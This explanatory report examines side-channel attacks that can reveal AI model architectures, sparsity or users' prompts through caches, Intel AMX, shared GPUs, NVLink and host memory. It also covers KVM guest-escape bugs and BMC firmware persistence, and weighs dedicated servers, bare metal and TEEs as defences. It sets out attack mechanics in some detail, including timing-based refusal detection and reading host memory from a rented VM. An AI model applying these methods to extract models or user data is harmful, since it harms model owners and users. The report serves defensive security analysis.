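# Dedicated servers and trusted execution environments as defences against side-channel theft of AI models

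## What side channels reveal about a model, and to whom

A trained AI model consists of an architecture, which is the type, size and order of its layers, and weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Both are expensive to produce, and many companies that sell access to a model keep them secret. The customer sends a prompt over the network and gets back an answer. But the hardware that computes the answer takes a certain amount of time, fills certain parts of a cache, draws power and gives off radio waves. A side channel is an unintended trace like these from which somebody can infer a secret. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *side channel*, gives sensitive data such as cryptographic keys as the usual target, and model weights are a newer one.

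An owner who runs a model on rented machines can buy two kinds of protection. A single-tenant server is a physical machine that the provider reserves for one customer, so no other customer's programs run beside the model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor or GPU whose contents the hardware shields from the machine's own system software, so even the provider's administrators cannot read the model directly from memory. How well either protects the model depends on what leaks and who can observe it.

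Running time is the simplest example of a leak. Suppose a processor does less work when either of the two numbers it multiplies is zero. A program with many zeros among its secret numbers then finishes sooner, and anyone who can time it precisely can estimate how many zeros there are. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) reports this behaviour in AMX, a unit for multiplying matrices in recent Intel server processors. A run of 1,000 multiplications took an average of 54,005 clock cycles when the data held no zeros, 45,953 when half the values were zero and 38,747 when all of them were.

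Dizani and colleagues used this timing difference to attack a single-layer network. The attacker sends the model a random pattern of zeros and non-zeros, then the same pattern inverted, and keeps whichever took longer. Multiplication takes extra time only when both the weight and the input are non-zero, so over many rounds the slow patterns tend to have non-zeros where the weights are non-zero. After 50 minutes, the method had correctly identified which of the 64 weights were zero, but it did not recover the values of the non-zero weights. Dizani and colleagues also argue that running the model inside SGX, an older Intel TEE, would not help, because the multiplication unit's timing is the same there.

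### What an attacker can take

Model extraction means recovering a model's architecture or weights, or producing a functional copy, which is a different set of weights that does the same job about as well. The architecture is a short description and leaks most easily. Coarse statistics about the weights are the next easiest to recover, such as their sparsity (what share are zero, and where they are) or the number of bits used to store each one. Exact weights are much harder to get, but a thief who wants to sell a competing service may not need them, since a functional copy would be enough.

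*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines four standards for comparing a copy *g* with its target *f*. Exact extraction requires the same architecture and the same weights. Functionally equivalent extraction requires only that *g(x)* = *f(x)* for every possible input *x*. Fidelity, a weaker standard, is the probability that *g* and *f* give the same label on an input drawn from a chosen distribution, so a copy with high fidelity repeats the target's mistakes. Task accuracy measures how often *g* is right, whether or not *f* is, so a copy can be accurate without repeating those mistakes.

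Jagielski and colleagues also explain why nobody can extract an exact copy of a typical network from its answers alone. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number *c* and dividing its outgoing weights by *c* changes the weights but not the network's answers. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning repeats the conclusion that exact extraction is impossible. But the argument applies only to an attacker who sees nothing beyond inputs and outputs, so it doesn't rule out exact extraction through a side channel, which exposes the computation on the actual weights.

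Some theft needs no side channel. An attacker can query a model many times and train a "substitute model" on the answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) mainly covers this method. Neither a private server nor a TEE blocks it. An attacker can also combine the two methods, because one who has already learned the architecture through a side channel has less to learn from queries.

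*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) recovered the layers, activation functions and weights of small networks on a microcontroller from timing and electromagnetic emissions. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) used a processor's cache to reduce the number of possible architectures for the layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, from more than 5.4 trillion to 16.

The same channels often leak the text that users send and receive. This harms the user rather than the model's owner, and the attacker needs to extract far less data than when stealing weights, since a prompt may be only a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A language model looks up one stored vector for each token. Semiconductor Engineering's *Cache Side-Channel Attacks On LLMs (MITRE, WPI)* summarises an attack in which a program on the same hardware checks the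 cache to see which vector the model has just fetched. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) instead tries to recover output tokens and prompts from electromagnetic emissions, targeting the final matrix multiplication, where the model scores every candidate for the next token. Showing that prompts leak therefore doesn't show that weights do, and a machine that protects the weights well may still leak its users' text.

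### Why the size of the model matters

A large language model has billions of weights, sometimes trillions, while a cryptographic key is only a few dozen bytes long. The AMX attack reveals only whether each weight is zero, at a rate of about 77 weights an hour. At that rate, testing a billion weights would take about 1,500 years.

Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, drew on the literature rather than a new experiment for *Spilling the Neural Tea*, an April 2026 post on the blog of SIGARCH, the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery. Rakin writes that side channels have recovered architectures "across the board", but that none can recover the weights of a model with billions of them in a scalable and predictable way. Rakin expects attackers to collect coarse facts such as sparsity, bit widths and the signs of weights, and to fill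 in the rest by training.

Measurements published that November support it for one kind of channel, a processor's power use. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who records power use without noise, a far better view than any real probe gives. Recovering the key of AES, the standard cipher, took fewer than ten traces, each the record of one run. An approximate copy of an eight-layer image classifier, with the same accuracy as the original, took 5,000 traces, and an exact copy can take more than 150,000. An approximate copy of VGG-11, which has 11 layers, took 20,000. The attack failed on ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to extract, even with 200,000 traces.

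VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have nearly the same number of weights, roughly 10 and 11 million, so the count alone cannot explain the gap. Depth is the main obstacle to the attack. Qaiss and colleagues found that the number of traces grows exponentially with the number of layers. A cipher scrambles its data, so each guess at the key predicts a distinct pattern of power use. Data in a neural network instead becomes less varied as it moves through the layers, until some weights are multiplied by almost nothing but zeros. Rounding adds to the difficulty because many candidate weights lead to the same rounded sum, and the attacker cannot tell them apart. An attack that fails to recover the whole model usually still recovers the early layers, which come out first, and a thief who has them needs less data to train the rest.

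All of these networks are tiny compared with a modern language model, so concluding from them that such a model is out of reach is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. There are also two large exceptions.

A fine-tuned adapter is a smaller target than a full model. Many companies take a base model that anyone can download and specialise it by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with *W + BA*. If *W* measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If *B* measures 4,096 by 8 and *A* measures 8 by 4,096, the adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Because the base model is public, an attacker has to extract only the adapter, as Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kraken*.

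The other exception is plain copying. *InferNet* (2023) describes a trade-off between how much of a model an attack recovers and how much access it requires, and ranks an attack named Hermes near the top on both. Hermes recorded the unencrypted traffic between processor and GPU and recovered the whole model without loss. An attacker who can read the weights in transit doesn't need to infer them, and a bigger model only takes longer to copy. TEEs are largely meant to prevent this. If a TEE fails in a way that exposes its memory, the model's size no longer protects the owner.

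### The parts of a server

Cloud providers commonly divide one physical server among several customers, called tenants. Tenants whose workloads share a server are co-tenants. The server's processor has many cores that run programs independently. With simultaneous multithreading (SMT), one core runs two threads at once, and the threads share its arithmetic units and innermost caches. When one thread is using a unit, the other has to wait and can measure how long it waits.

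A cache is a small memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Reading from it is much faster than reading from main memory, so a program can time its own reads to find out whether another program has pushed its data out of the cache. Leaks through shared processor parts like this are called microarchitectural side channels.

The hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines, each of which looks to its tenant like a whole computer. It controls which core each virtual machine runs on, when it runs, and which memory it uses, and it can read everything in that memory unless the hardware prevents it. The hypervisor runs on top of the firmware, the code stored on the board and in the chips that starts the machine and configures the processor before any other software runs. A tenant can do little to inspect either the hypervisor or the firmware.

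The memory bus is the set of wires between the processor and its memory modules. Data too large for the cache has to cross it, including most of the weights of a large model running on the processor. Big models usually run on a GPU, a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units and its own memory, attached to the processor by another link. GPUs also leak information. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks on AI hardware (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026), describes an attack that recovered layer dimensions from the delays that arise when a GPU switches between two customers' programs.

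### Three attackers and two defences

Three kinds of attacker could exploit these side channels. A co-tenant rents space on the same machine and runs ordinary programs there. A host operator controls the hypervisor, either as the provider's own administrator or as an intruder who has taken it over. The third attacker has physical access and can attach a probe or a device to the board. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, rank attackers in a similar way, with physical access as the most powerful position. They note that a platform's owner may control both the privileged software and the hardware, so the operator and the person with the probe can work for the same company. They rank the remote user, who only sends queries, lowest, but that user is present whatever hardware the model runs on.

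The most important TEE for rented servers is the confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the hypervisor cannot read by ordinary means. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, encrypts memory and uses hardware to control which virtual machine owns each memory page. Intel's version is TDX. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the hypervisor still creates and destroys confidential VMs and manages their access to system resources. The customer can check the setup remotely through attestation, a hardware-signed report of which software the TEE is running and on what kind of chip.

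In principle, the two defences address different attackers. A dedicated server should completely stop a co-tenant, who needs to run a program on the same machine, but by itself it does not protect against an operator who still runs the hypervisor or a person who can open the case. A confidential VM should stop the operator from reading or altering the model in memory, and AMD's white paper describes SEV-SNP as protection against a malicious hypervisor. A confidential VM also adds encryption and ownership checks to the existing separation between virtual machines, but it may still share a cache with a co-tenant. The claimed protection against physical access is narrow. AMD's Brijesh Singh states in his slides that it prevents "offline" attacks such as cold boot, in which a thief reads memory chips after cutting the power.

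AMD's promise also does not cover most of the traces described above. Its threat-model table, reproduced by the software index Rust Digger, marks no protection against an attacker who watches a virtual machine through the cache, its pattern of page use or the processor's performance counters. In its security bulletin *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, AMD places further attacks by a malicious hypervisor outside its threat model and advises developers to write constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on secret values. Dizani and colleagues consider that advice a poor fit for AI libraries, whose developers tune them for speed. AMD also treats an attack that requires access to the motherboard as out of scope, so its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces no fix. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (May 2026) lists as an open problem how far language models' characteristic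 memory-access patterns leak from a TEE.

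## Leaks between customers who share a server

Customers who share a server cannot read each other's memory directly, but their programs slow each other down when they use the same part of the hardware. Most attacks between customers exploit this. The attacker's program repeatedly uses a shared part and records how long each use takes. A use takes longer when the victim's program is using the same part or has pushed the attacker's data out of it. After a few seconds, the attacker has a trace, a long list of delays that rise and fall with the victim's work.

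To interpret the trace, the attacker uses a classifier, a program that assigns a new trace to the model it most resembles. The attacker trains it beforehand by running a set of known models on a similar machine and recording 50 or 100 traces of each. The classifier can identify only models that the attacker already has, so if the victim runs an unreleased model, the attacker can at best learn the name of a similar one.

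Many studies also report the speed of a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate. The sender keeps the shared part busy to signal a one and stays idle to signal a zero, and the receiver reads the message from its own delays. The speed shows the most information the shared part can carry, and a victim who isn't trying to send anything leaks far less.

### Processor caches and matrix units

A cache consists of many small sets, and each memory address belongs to one of them. If an attacker fills a set with its own data and later finds that reading it back is slow, the victim has used an address in the same set. As *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) explains, the two programs don't need to share memory for this, but many addresses map to each set, so the attacker can't tell exactly which one the victim used. The attack in that paper monitors the L1 cache, which belongs to a single core, so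 the attacker's thread has to run on the victim's core through simultaneous multithreading (SMT).

An attacker can track the victim's memory use more precisely by flushing one particular item from the cache and checking later whether the victim has loaded it again. This requires memory pages that both programs share, such as those of a common software library. With shared pages, the attack works between cores and even between processors in different sockets, according to *I Know What You Said* (2025). Customers in separate virtual machines normally do not share pages unless the provider merges duplicates to save memory.

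With either method, the attacker learns which addresses a program reads but not the values stored there. A secret leaks only if it affects which addresses the program reads, as a prompt does when the model looks up its tokens. Ordinary matrix multiplication reads every weight in a fixed order, whatever its value, so the trace can reveal the size of the matrices but not the numbers in them. *Cache Telepathy* used these sizes to narrow down the layers of VGG-16.

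Intel's AMX unit is an exception, because its speed depends on the numbers it multiplies. Dizani and colleagues attacked a model on a server with a Xeon Gold 5420+ processor, using a process that had no special privileges and could run on a different core from the model. Their target had a single layer with 64 weights. The attack got 60 percent of the weights right after five minutes and all of them after 50 minutes. In a deeper network, the attacker would control only the inputs to the first layer, because each later layer works on the output of the one before.

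*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) uses a different property of AMX. The processor switches off idle parts of the unit, and waking them takes time. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles if the unit has just been used and up to 20,000 after a long pause. An attacker running a program on the same core can time that program's multiplications to tell whether the model has used AMX recently.

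Some networks stop early when they are confident of the answer, and they tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. The attack detected these early stops and used them to infer whether an input had been part of the training data. It was right 81 percent of the time for a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, and more than 99 percent of the time for a convolutional network. It also identified which "expert", or sub-network, a mixture-of-experts model had chosen for an input, with 100 percent success. The attack revealed information about the training data and the user's input but recovered no weights.

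Turning SMT off does not stop this attack, because the two programs take turns on the core. Lenovo released firmware in June 2024 that blocks the most serious variants, but Dizani and colleagues' attack still worked with it installed.

### One GPU, several customers

One customer often doesn't need the whole of a large GPU, so providers divide it. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) offers the least separation. It lets programs run at the same time on the same streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of arithmetic units that make up a GPU. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026) examines the unit that handles nearly all of a block's memory reads and writes. The memory inside a block has 32 banks. If the threads of one instruction request *n* different words from the same bank, the access takes 2(*n* − 1) extra cycles on an A100 or H100, and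 a program in another process can measure the resulting congestion. A covert channel that used this congestion ran at 20 megabits per second on a V100 and 44 on an H100. A single malicious group of 32 threads also slowed a neighbour's matrix multiplication by up to 750 times on an A100.

Han and Talbot also recovered a complete 128-bit AES key, but they timed the encryption program directly rather than observing it from a neighbouring process. The result doesn't carry over to model weights. The bytes of an AES key determine which table entries the program reads, which changes the pattern of bank conflicts, but the weights of an ordinary layer don't affect which addresses the program reads.

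NVIDIA's vGPU system gives each customer a virtual machine and lets the machines take turns on the GPU for a few milliseconds at a time. Because two customers never use the GPU at the same moment, an attacker has to look for traces left by the victim's turn. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that uses the GPU's TLBs, which store recent address translations. On an A10, a GPU that several cloud providers rent out in this way, an attacker who controlled only their own virtual machine identified the websites that another customer visited, with up to 91 percent accuracy. The researchers did not try to identify AI models. NVIDIA decided that the leak was not a bug, but said that newer GPUs will isolate TLBs better.

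Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) goes further than either system. It splits a GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own multiprocessors, memory controllers and memory channels. Each instance also has its own slices of the L2 cache, which the whole chip otherwise shares. NVIDIA's documentation presents this as protection against cache attacks.

Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Behind Bars*, confirmed on an H100 that one instance cannot push another's data out of the cache, but they found that instances still interfere with each other through memory barriers, which force earlier memory operations to finish before later ones start. A barrier in one instance slows a certain kind of read in the others. The GPU issues barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, a function that runs on the GPU, so an attacker without special privileges can detect the launches by timing its own reads.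 A language model launches kernels in one pattern while it processes the prompt and in another while it generates the answer token by token. The attacker can identify the model from these patterns and estimate the number of input and output tokens from the length of each phase.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an attack on MIG on the GH200, a module that joins an Arm processor to a Hopper GPU. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, and after 256 reads from the same region the driver moves the page in use into the GPU's own memory. MIG instances share the driver and the hardware counters that trigger the move. The attacker reads one of its own pages until it qualifies to be moved, then counts how many more reads it can make before the page moves. On an idle machine the count is 20 to 30. If the victim is launching work or allocating memory, the driver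 is busy, so the move takes longer and the count rises. The attacker needs only a user account and its own MIG instance.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded 100 traces for each of 20 language models, and their best classifier named the right model 94 percent of the time. The models were small, with at most about three billion weights. Accuracy fell to 72 percent when they trained a classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, still far above the 5 percent expected from guessing. That test relied on the burst of activity when a model loads. A service normally keeps its model loaded between requests, so an attacker who arrives later would miss the burst.

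An attacker who knows which model is running can estimate the length of a request from the time it takes. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the estimate was off by 4.6 tokens on average. The test used 20 short prompts, with 23 to 146 tokens of input and output together, and the model handled one request at a time. Commercial servers usually process many requests in one batch, which would make individual requests harder to time.

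NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who don't trust each other do not share NVLink, the company's high-speed link between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not depend on a shared link.

### Customers on separate GPUs

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes the leaks inside the chip, but the GPUs in a server still share connections. Large models often run on several GPUs that exchange data over NVLink. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) measured how one program's traffic delays another's on a DGX-1 server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. The paper's covert channel reached 70.59 kilobits per second on the Google machine, with an error rate of 4.78 percent.

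An attacker without administrator rights also tried to tell 18 applications apart. Eight were molecular simulations and ten were neural networks in training, of which the most complex were image classifiers such as ResNet-50. The attacker's classifier used only timing data on Google's machine. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was about 97 percent when the victim used two GPUs and 73 percent when the victim used eight. Both GPU models are old, and Zhang and colleagues did not test later generations of NVLink.

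In these experiments the attacker and victim used the same system. An attacker in a separate virtual machine cannot slow the victim's transfers, so Zhang and colleagues instead read NVLink's performance counters, which record how much data crosses each link. NVIDIA's newer drivers can restrict access to the counters, but a cloud customer can install an older driver in its own virtual machine. The attacker used the counters to identify which of 50 animated characters the victim was rendering, with a score of 88.57 percent. Zhang and colleagues did not try to recognise neural networks this way. They also created both virtual machines themselves, inside one four-GPU machine rented from Google, so the experiment does not show that Google puts different customers on linked GPUs.

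GPUs with no link between them may still use the same main memory. They use it heavily when a model is too big for the GPU and part of it has to stay in main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker one GPU and the victim another. The attacker, an ordinary user, repeatedly read its own buffer in main memory and timed the reads. When the victim's GPU writes to many different pages, the server has to look up each page's location. Song and colleagues conclude that these look-ups compete with the attacker's reads at the memory controller, the circuit that handles requests to memory.

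Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, the delays disappeared when Song and colleagues turned off address translation for devices, and returned when they turned it back on. In the second, on a server with two memory controllers, a victim sharing the attacker's controller added 336 nanoseconds to a read that normally took 845, while a victim on the other controller added 0.3 nanoseconds. A provider can therefore block the attack by placing the two customers on separate controllers.

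The covert channel ran at only 20 bits per second in the main test, but an answer from a language model can take many seconds, and the attacker only has to see when it starts and ends. Longer answers take longer to produce, so the timing indicates their relative length. In tests on five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, using answer lengths the researchers had set in advance, the attacker ranked the answers by length almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.998. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.80 when the model's answers were not held to a set length. In three of nine runs on the larger models, the attack failed because it could not separate one answer from the next.

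The duration can also reveal that a model has refused a request, if its refusals are short. Detecting refusals this way had a balanced accuracy of 95.5 percent on one small model and was less reliable on Qwen2.5-14B. It failed on Mistral-7B, which answered the forbidden prompts at full length.

Ordinary commercial serving may be safe from this attack, because the attack needs a steady flow of data from the GPU to main memory. On a production setup combining the programs vLLM and LMCache, the data moved in bursts and the attacker did no better than chance. Requests a second or less apart also merged in the trace.

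### Recognising a model and copying it

None of these studies recovered the weights of a large model. Only Dizani and colleagues learned anything about individual weights, namely which of 64 were zero. The others recognised a model from a list of candidates or learned something about its users or training data.

Identifying the model still has some value to an attacker. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that every model has its own weaknesses, so an attacker who knows which one a service uses can design inputs to exploit them. If the owner has fine-tuned a public model, the attacker also learns which base model the adapter belongs to. But if a developer's secret is the weights of its own model, identifying the model reveals little that a competitor could sell.

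Recording contention for longer would probably not reveal the model's weights. Contention shows when a program uses a hardware component and how heavily, and an ordinary layer performs the same operations in the same order whatever its weights are. The attacker would need hardware that, like AMX, runs at different speeds for different values.

A covert channel could carry the weights themselves, but only if the attacker already has a program that runs alongside the model and can read them, for example through a compromised software library. Sending out 70 billion weights of 16 bits each would take about seven hours at Han and Talbot's rate of 44 megabits per second. It would take half a year over NVLink at 70.59 kilobits per second, and more than 1,700 years through main memory at 20 bits per second.

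The attacks through caches, shared GPUs, NVLink and main memory all require the attacker to run a program on the victim's server, so a model's owner can prevent them by renting the whole server. The AMX attacks differ because, although Dizani and colleagues put their attacker on the same server, it used only a clock and the model's interface. They measured a timing gap of about 15,000 cycles over 1,000 multiplications, or roughly ten microseconds. Network delays vary by more than that, so a remote attacker would need many more repetitions.

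Kalyanapu and colleagues describe remote versions of their attack, in which a customer times the replies to its own requests or an eavesdropper on the network times the replies to someone else's. For one Transformer, the timing of training examples and other inputs differed by about 500,000 cycles. This is a fraction of a millisecond, but a difference that large is much easier to detect remotely. An owner can hide such differences by adding random delays, or make them slower to measure by limiting the number of queries, but both make the service less responsive. Keeping AMX active avoids this slowdown, but Dizani and colleagues found that it uses 2.59 to 12.33 percent more power.

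## Dedicated servers and bare metal

A customer who doesn't want to share a server can choose among several levels of single tenancy. These levels differ in which parts of the server other customers can still use and how much of the provider's software remains on it.

### From a reserved GPU to a private building

The weakest grade is a whole GPU on a shared host. The customer rents a virtual machine with one or more GPUs attached, and nobody else's programs run on those chips. This prevents leaks between customers sharing one GPU but not leaks between separate GPUs, because other customers' virtual machines still use the same processor, main memory and hypervisor. The server also usually reads the weights from disk or the network into main memory before copying them to the GPU, so another customer who can read main memory at that moment doesn't need to attack the GPU.

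A dedicated instance is a virtual machine on a server that only one customer uses. Virtual machines on EC2, Amazon's server-rental service, run by default on hardware that several accounts may share, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances*. A Dedicated Instance does not share its server with any other account, even one that the same company pays for. It may still share the server with ordinary virtual machines from its own account, so a badly secured test machine could run on the same server as the model.

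A dedicated host is the same kind of server, but the customer controls placement. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts* explains that the customer can see which physical server each virtual machine runs on and can tie a virtual machine to one server. Google's sole-tenant nodes and Microsoft's Azure Dedicated Host are comparable products. AWS states that its two versions do not differ in performance, security or hardware, but control over placement lets the customer keep the test machine away from the model.

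The benefit of a dedicated server depends on how well the provider already separates customers on shared hardware. AWS designs EC2 so that customers never share L1 or L2 caches or the threads of a core, according to *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*. This already blocks attacks that have to run on the victim's own core, such as the one that monitors the L1 cache for tokens. A dedicated server on AWS therefore mainly keeps other customers off the parts that serve many cores, such as the memory controllers. The benefit is larger with a provider that lets two customers share a core.

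A bare-metal server also removes the provider's hypervisor, so the customer's operating system runs directly on the processor. AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all rent such servers, as do newer AI specialists such as CoreWeave and Lambda, which promote them mainly for speed, according to Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI*. Some of the provider's equipment stays in the machine. AWS, for example, attaches its own boards, called Nitro Cards, to handle storage and networking. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes them as physically connected to the main board but logically isolated from it.

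The highest grade is hardware that the model's owner buys and keeps in its own building or in a locked cage in someone else's data centre. No earlier customer has used the machine, and the owner's staff administer it, with the same powers that a cloud provider's administrators would have. If the hardware is in a rented cage, the data centre's operator still controls the building.

### Escaping from a neighbouring virtual machine

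The neighbours in the previous section inferred facts about a model from delays, but a bug in the hypervisor can let a neighbour read the model directly. In November 2026 the security firm Terra Security published an analysis of one such bug, CVE-2026-99312, in KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that the firm's researchers had rented a virtual machine from the cloud provider DigitalOcean and read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory from inside it.

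KVM confines each virtual machine with a nested page table, which translates the machine's memory addresses into real addresses on the host. The processor finds this table by following a pointer. Some hosts allow nested virtualization, in which one virtual machine runs another inside it. When a reset signal stopped the inner machine, KVM failed to restore the outer machine's pointer, leaving it pointing to a page of memory that the kernel had already freed. Once the kernel reused that page, the attacker could fill it with forged entries pointing to any page of the host's memory, and the processor treated them as the real table.

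The researchers only read memory on DigitalOcean's server, but on their own server they also changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory, which suggests that an attacker could take over the whole machine.

This is far more serious than anything a neighbour has achieved by measuring delays. A model with 60 billion 16-bit weights takes up 120 gigabytes, so it would fit in the memory the researchers read, and the copy would be exact. If the model runs on a GPU, its weights may no longer be in main memory when the attacker looks. But main memory often holds passwords and encryption keys, which may be enough to fetch the weights from storage.

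The attack works only on hosts with AMD processors and nested virtualization switched on, and the attacker must have full control of a virtual machine there. Many of the providers the researchers surveyed had left nested virtualization off. DigitalOcean has patched its servers. Nobody has reported an attack outside research, but this is weak reassurance because nobody has published a way to detect past attempts. The Linux kernel's security team scored the flaw 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.6 on the view that it can only crash a machine, which is hard to reconcile with the result on DigitalOcean.

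CVE-2026-99312 was also the latest of at least five KVM flaws in five months that could let a guest reach the host:

- In July and August, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* announced fixes for two of them. The July flaw, named Januscape, also involved nested virtualization. Google patched its servers while they were running and saw no sign of an attack in either case.
- In September came a flaw in KVM on ARM processors, the subject of The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026).
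- In October it was PwnEscape. Cimpanu (2026), in *PwnEscape vulnerability lets you escape KVM*, traces it to network packets that a guest could change after the kernel had checked them. Researchers used it to read host memory in the live service of Vercel, a web-hosting company, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026).

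Patching removes only known bugs. A 2022 patch for another security flaw introduced CVE-2026-99312, which went unnoticed for almost four years. Single tenancy also protects against undiscovered bugs of this kind, because strangers have no virtual machine on the server to attack from. A customer with a whole GPU on a shared host lacks this protection, which is the main reason to reserve the host and not just the GPU.

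A dedicated host still has the bug, so an intruder who breaks into one of the customer's virtual machines could use it to reach the others. A bare-metal server has no provider hypervisor to escape from, but a customer who installs KVM there has to patch it.

### Administrators and management controllers

A dedicated host still runs the provider's hypervisor, and AWS notes that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. AWS says, however, that its own Nitro hypervisor limits staff to a small set of functions, with no interactive shell (*Host and Instance Features*), and that staff have no technical means of reading a customer's content.

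In conference slides, AWS (2026) reports that the security firm NCC Group reviewed the architecture in 2023 and affirmed these claims. The slides also present a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, with a formally verified separation between virtual machines. This is better evidence than a promise in a contract, but customers can't tell from a design review whether the machine they have rented follows the design.

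An attacker may also exploit the software that customers use to manage their servers and files. In October 2026, Google disclosed in Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* that a flaw in its server-rental service let users copy disk data without the necessary permission. An earlier flaw in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI models, made it possible to steal models. According to Google Cloud, the attacker could guess the name of a storage area that another customer's software would use and create that storage area first. Neither attack requires running a program on the victim's server, so a dedicated server does not protect against them.

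Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main board with its own firmware and network connection. Administrators use it to restart the server, reinstall its software and update its firmware, even when the main processor is off. An intruder who controls the BMC can do the same. In March 2025 Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that lets a remote attacker bypass the login on BMCs running AMI's widely used MegaRAC firmware. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10 and was the first BMC flaw to enter the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

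### What the previous customer may leave behind

Cloud providers rent the same physical server to one customer after another. In 2019 Eclypsium described an attack called Cloudborne, in which a customer alters the firmware of the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), or adds a user account to it, before handing the server back. If the provider doesn't rewrite the firmware, the change remains when the next customer rents the server. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove it, because the firmware is stored elsewhere.

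Bare metal removes the hypervisor, which closes one route for an attacker but makes this attack easier. On an ordinary cloud server the hypervisor stands between the customer and the firmware, while a bare-metal customer works directly on the hardware. Eclypsium sells products against such attacks, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, and it does not report that anyone has stolen a model this way. But its demonstration and the later exploitation of MegaRAC show that the risk is more than theoretical.

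Providers erase disks between customers, often by deleting the key that encrypts the data. According to the consultancy Xebia, the hardware in AWS's Nitro servers encrypts everything on the local disks with keys that never leave the device. AWS deletes the keys when a customer leaves, which makes the remaining data unreadable. This protects the departing customer's weights, but it doesn't clean the firmware for the next customer.

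Providers can rewrite the firmware on every chip between customers or use a hardware root of trust, a component that checks the firmware's digital signature before the machine runs it. Google uses a security chip called Titan for this. The signature check rejects firmware that an attacker has modified, but it may accept an old, properly signed version with a known flaw unless the component also checks the version number.

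### Checking what runs beneath the operating system

A bare-metal customer relies on the provider's assurance that nothing else is running beneath the operating system. The operating system can't reliably confirm this, because its information about the hardware comes through whatever is below it. Altered firmware or a small hidden hypervisor could make its checks return the same results as on a machine with neither.

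Measured boot provides some evidence. Each piece of startup code computes a hash of the next piece, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes, before running it. The fingerprints go into registers in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the board. Software can't simply write a value into these registers. It can only extend them, by the rule

*new value = H(old value ‖ fingerprint)*

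where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. The final value depends on every piece of code and on the order in which they ran. Malicious code that runs early leaves a different value, and nothing that runs later can feasibly change it back. The customer sends the TPM a random number, and the TPM returns the register values and that number under its signature, so an attacker cannot reuse an old report. The customer then compares the values with those of firmware known to be clean.

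Measured boot has several gaps. Nothing measures the first piece of code that runs, so the hardware has to protect it. The BMC runs its own firmware, which the measurements may not cover. The customer also needs the correct values from the provider or manufacturer to compare with the measurements. A clean report at startup doesn't rule out a later break-in, so Eclypsium recommends continuous firmware monitoring as well as measured boot.

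A TEE goes further than measured boot because the processor itself signs the attestation report. A bare-metal server with neither gives the customer no hardware proof. In 2025 AWS introduced attestation for EC2 instances, which lets a customer check the software inside a virtual machine, but the customer still has to trust AWS for the layers below it.

### Leaks between the customer's own programs

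A single-tenant server still runs a lot of software, including monitoring tools and libraries from other companies. Some AI services also run code that the model has written for a user. If an attacker controls any of this software, they can try to steal the model through side channels, as another tenant could on a shared server.

In November 2026 Google warned customers about three flaws of this kind in Turin, the fifth generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. An attacker who can run code on the same core may be able to infer data from other programs or from the operating system's kernel, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). All three are Transient Scheduler Attacks, which AMD first disclosed in July 2025 for earlier processors.

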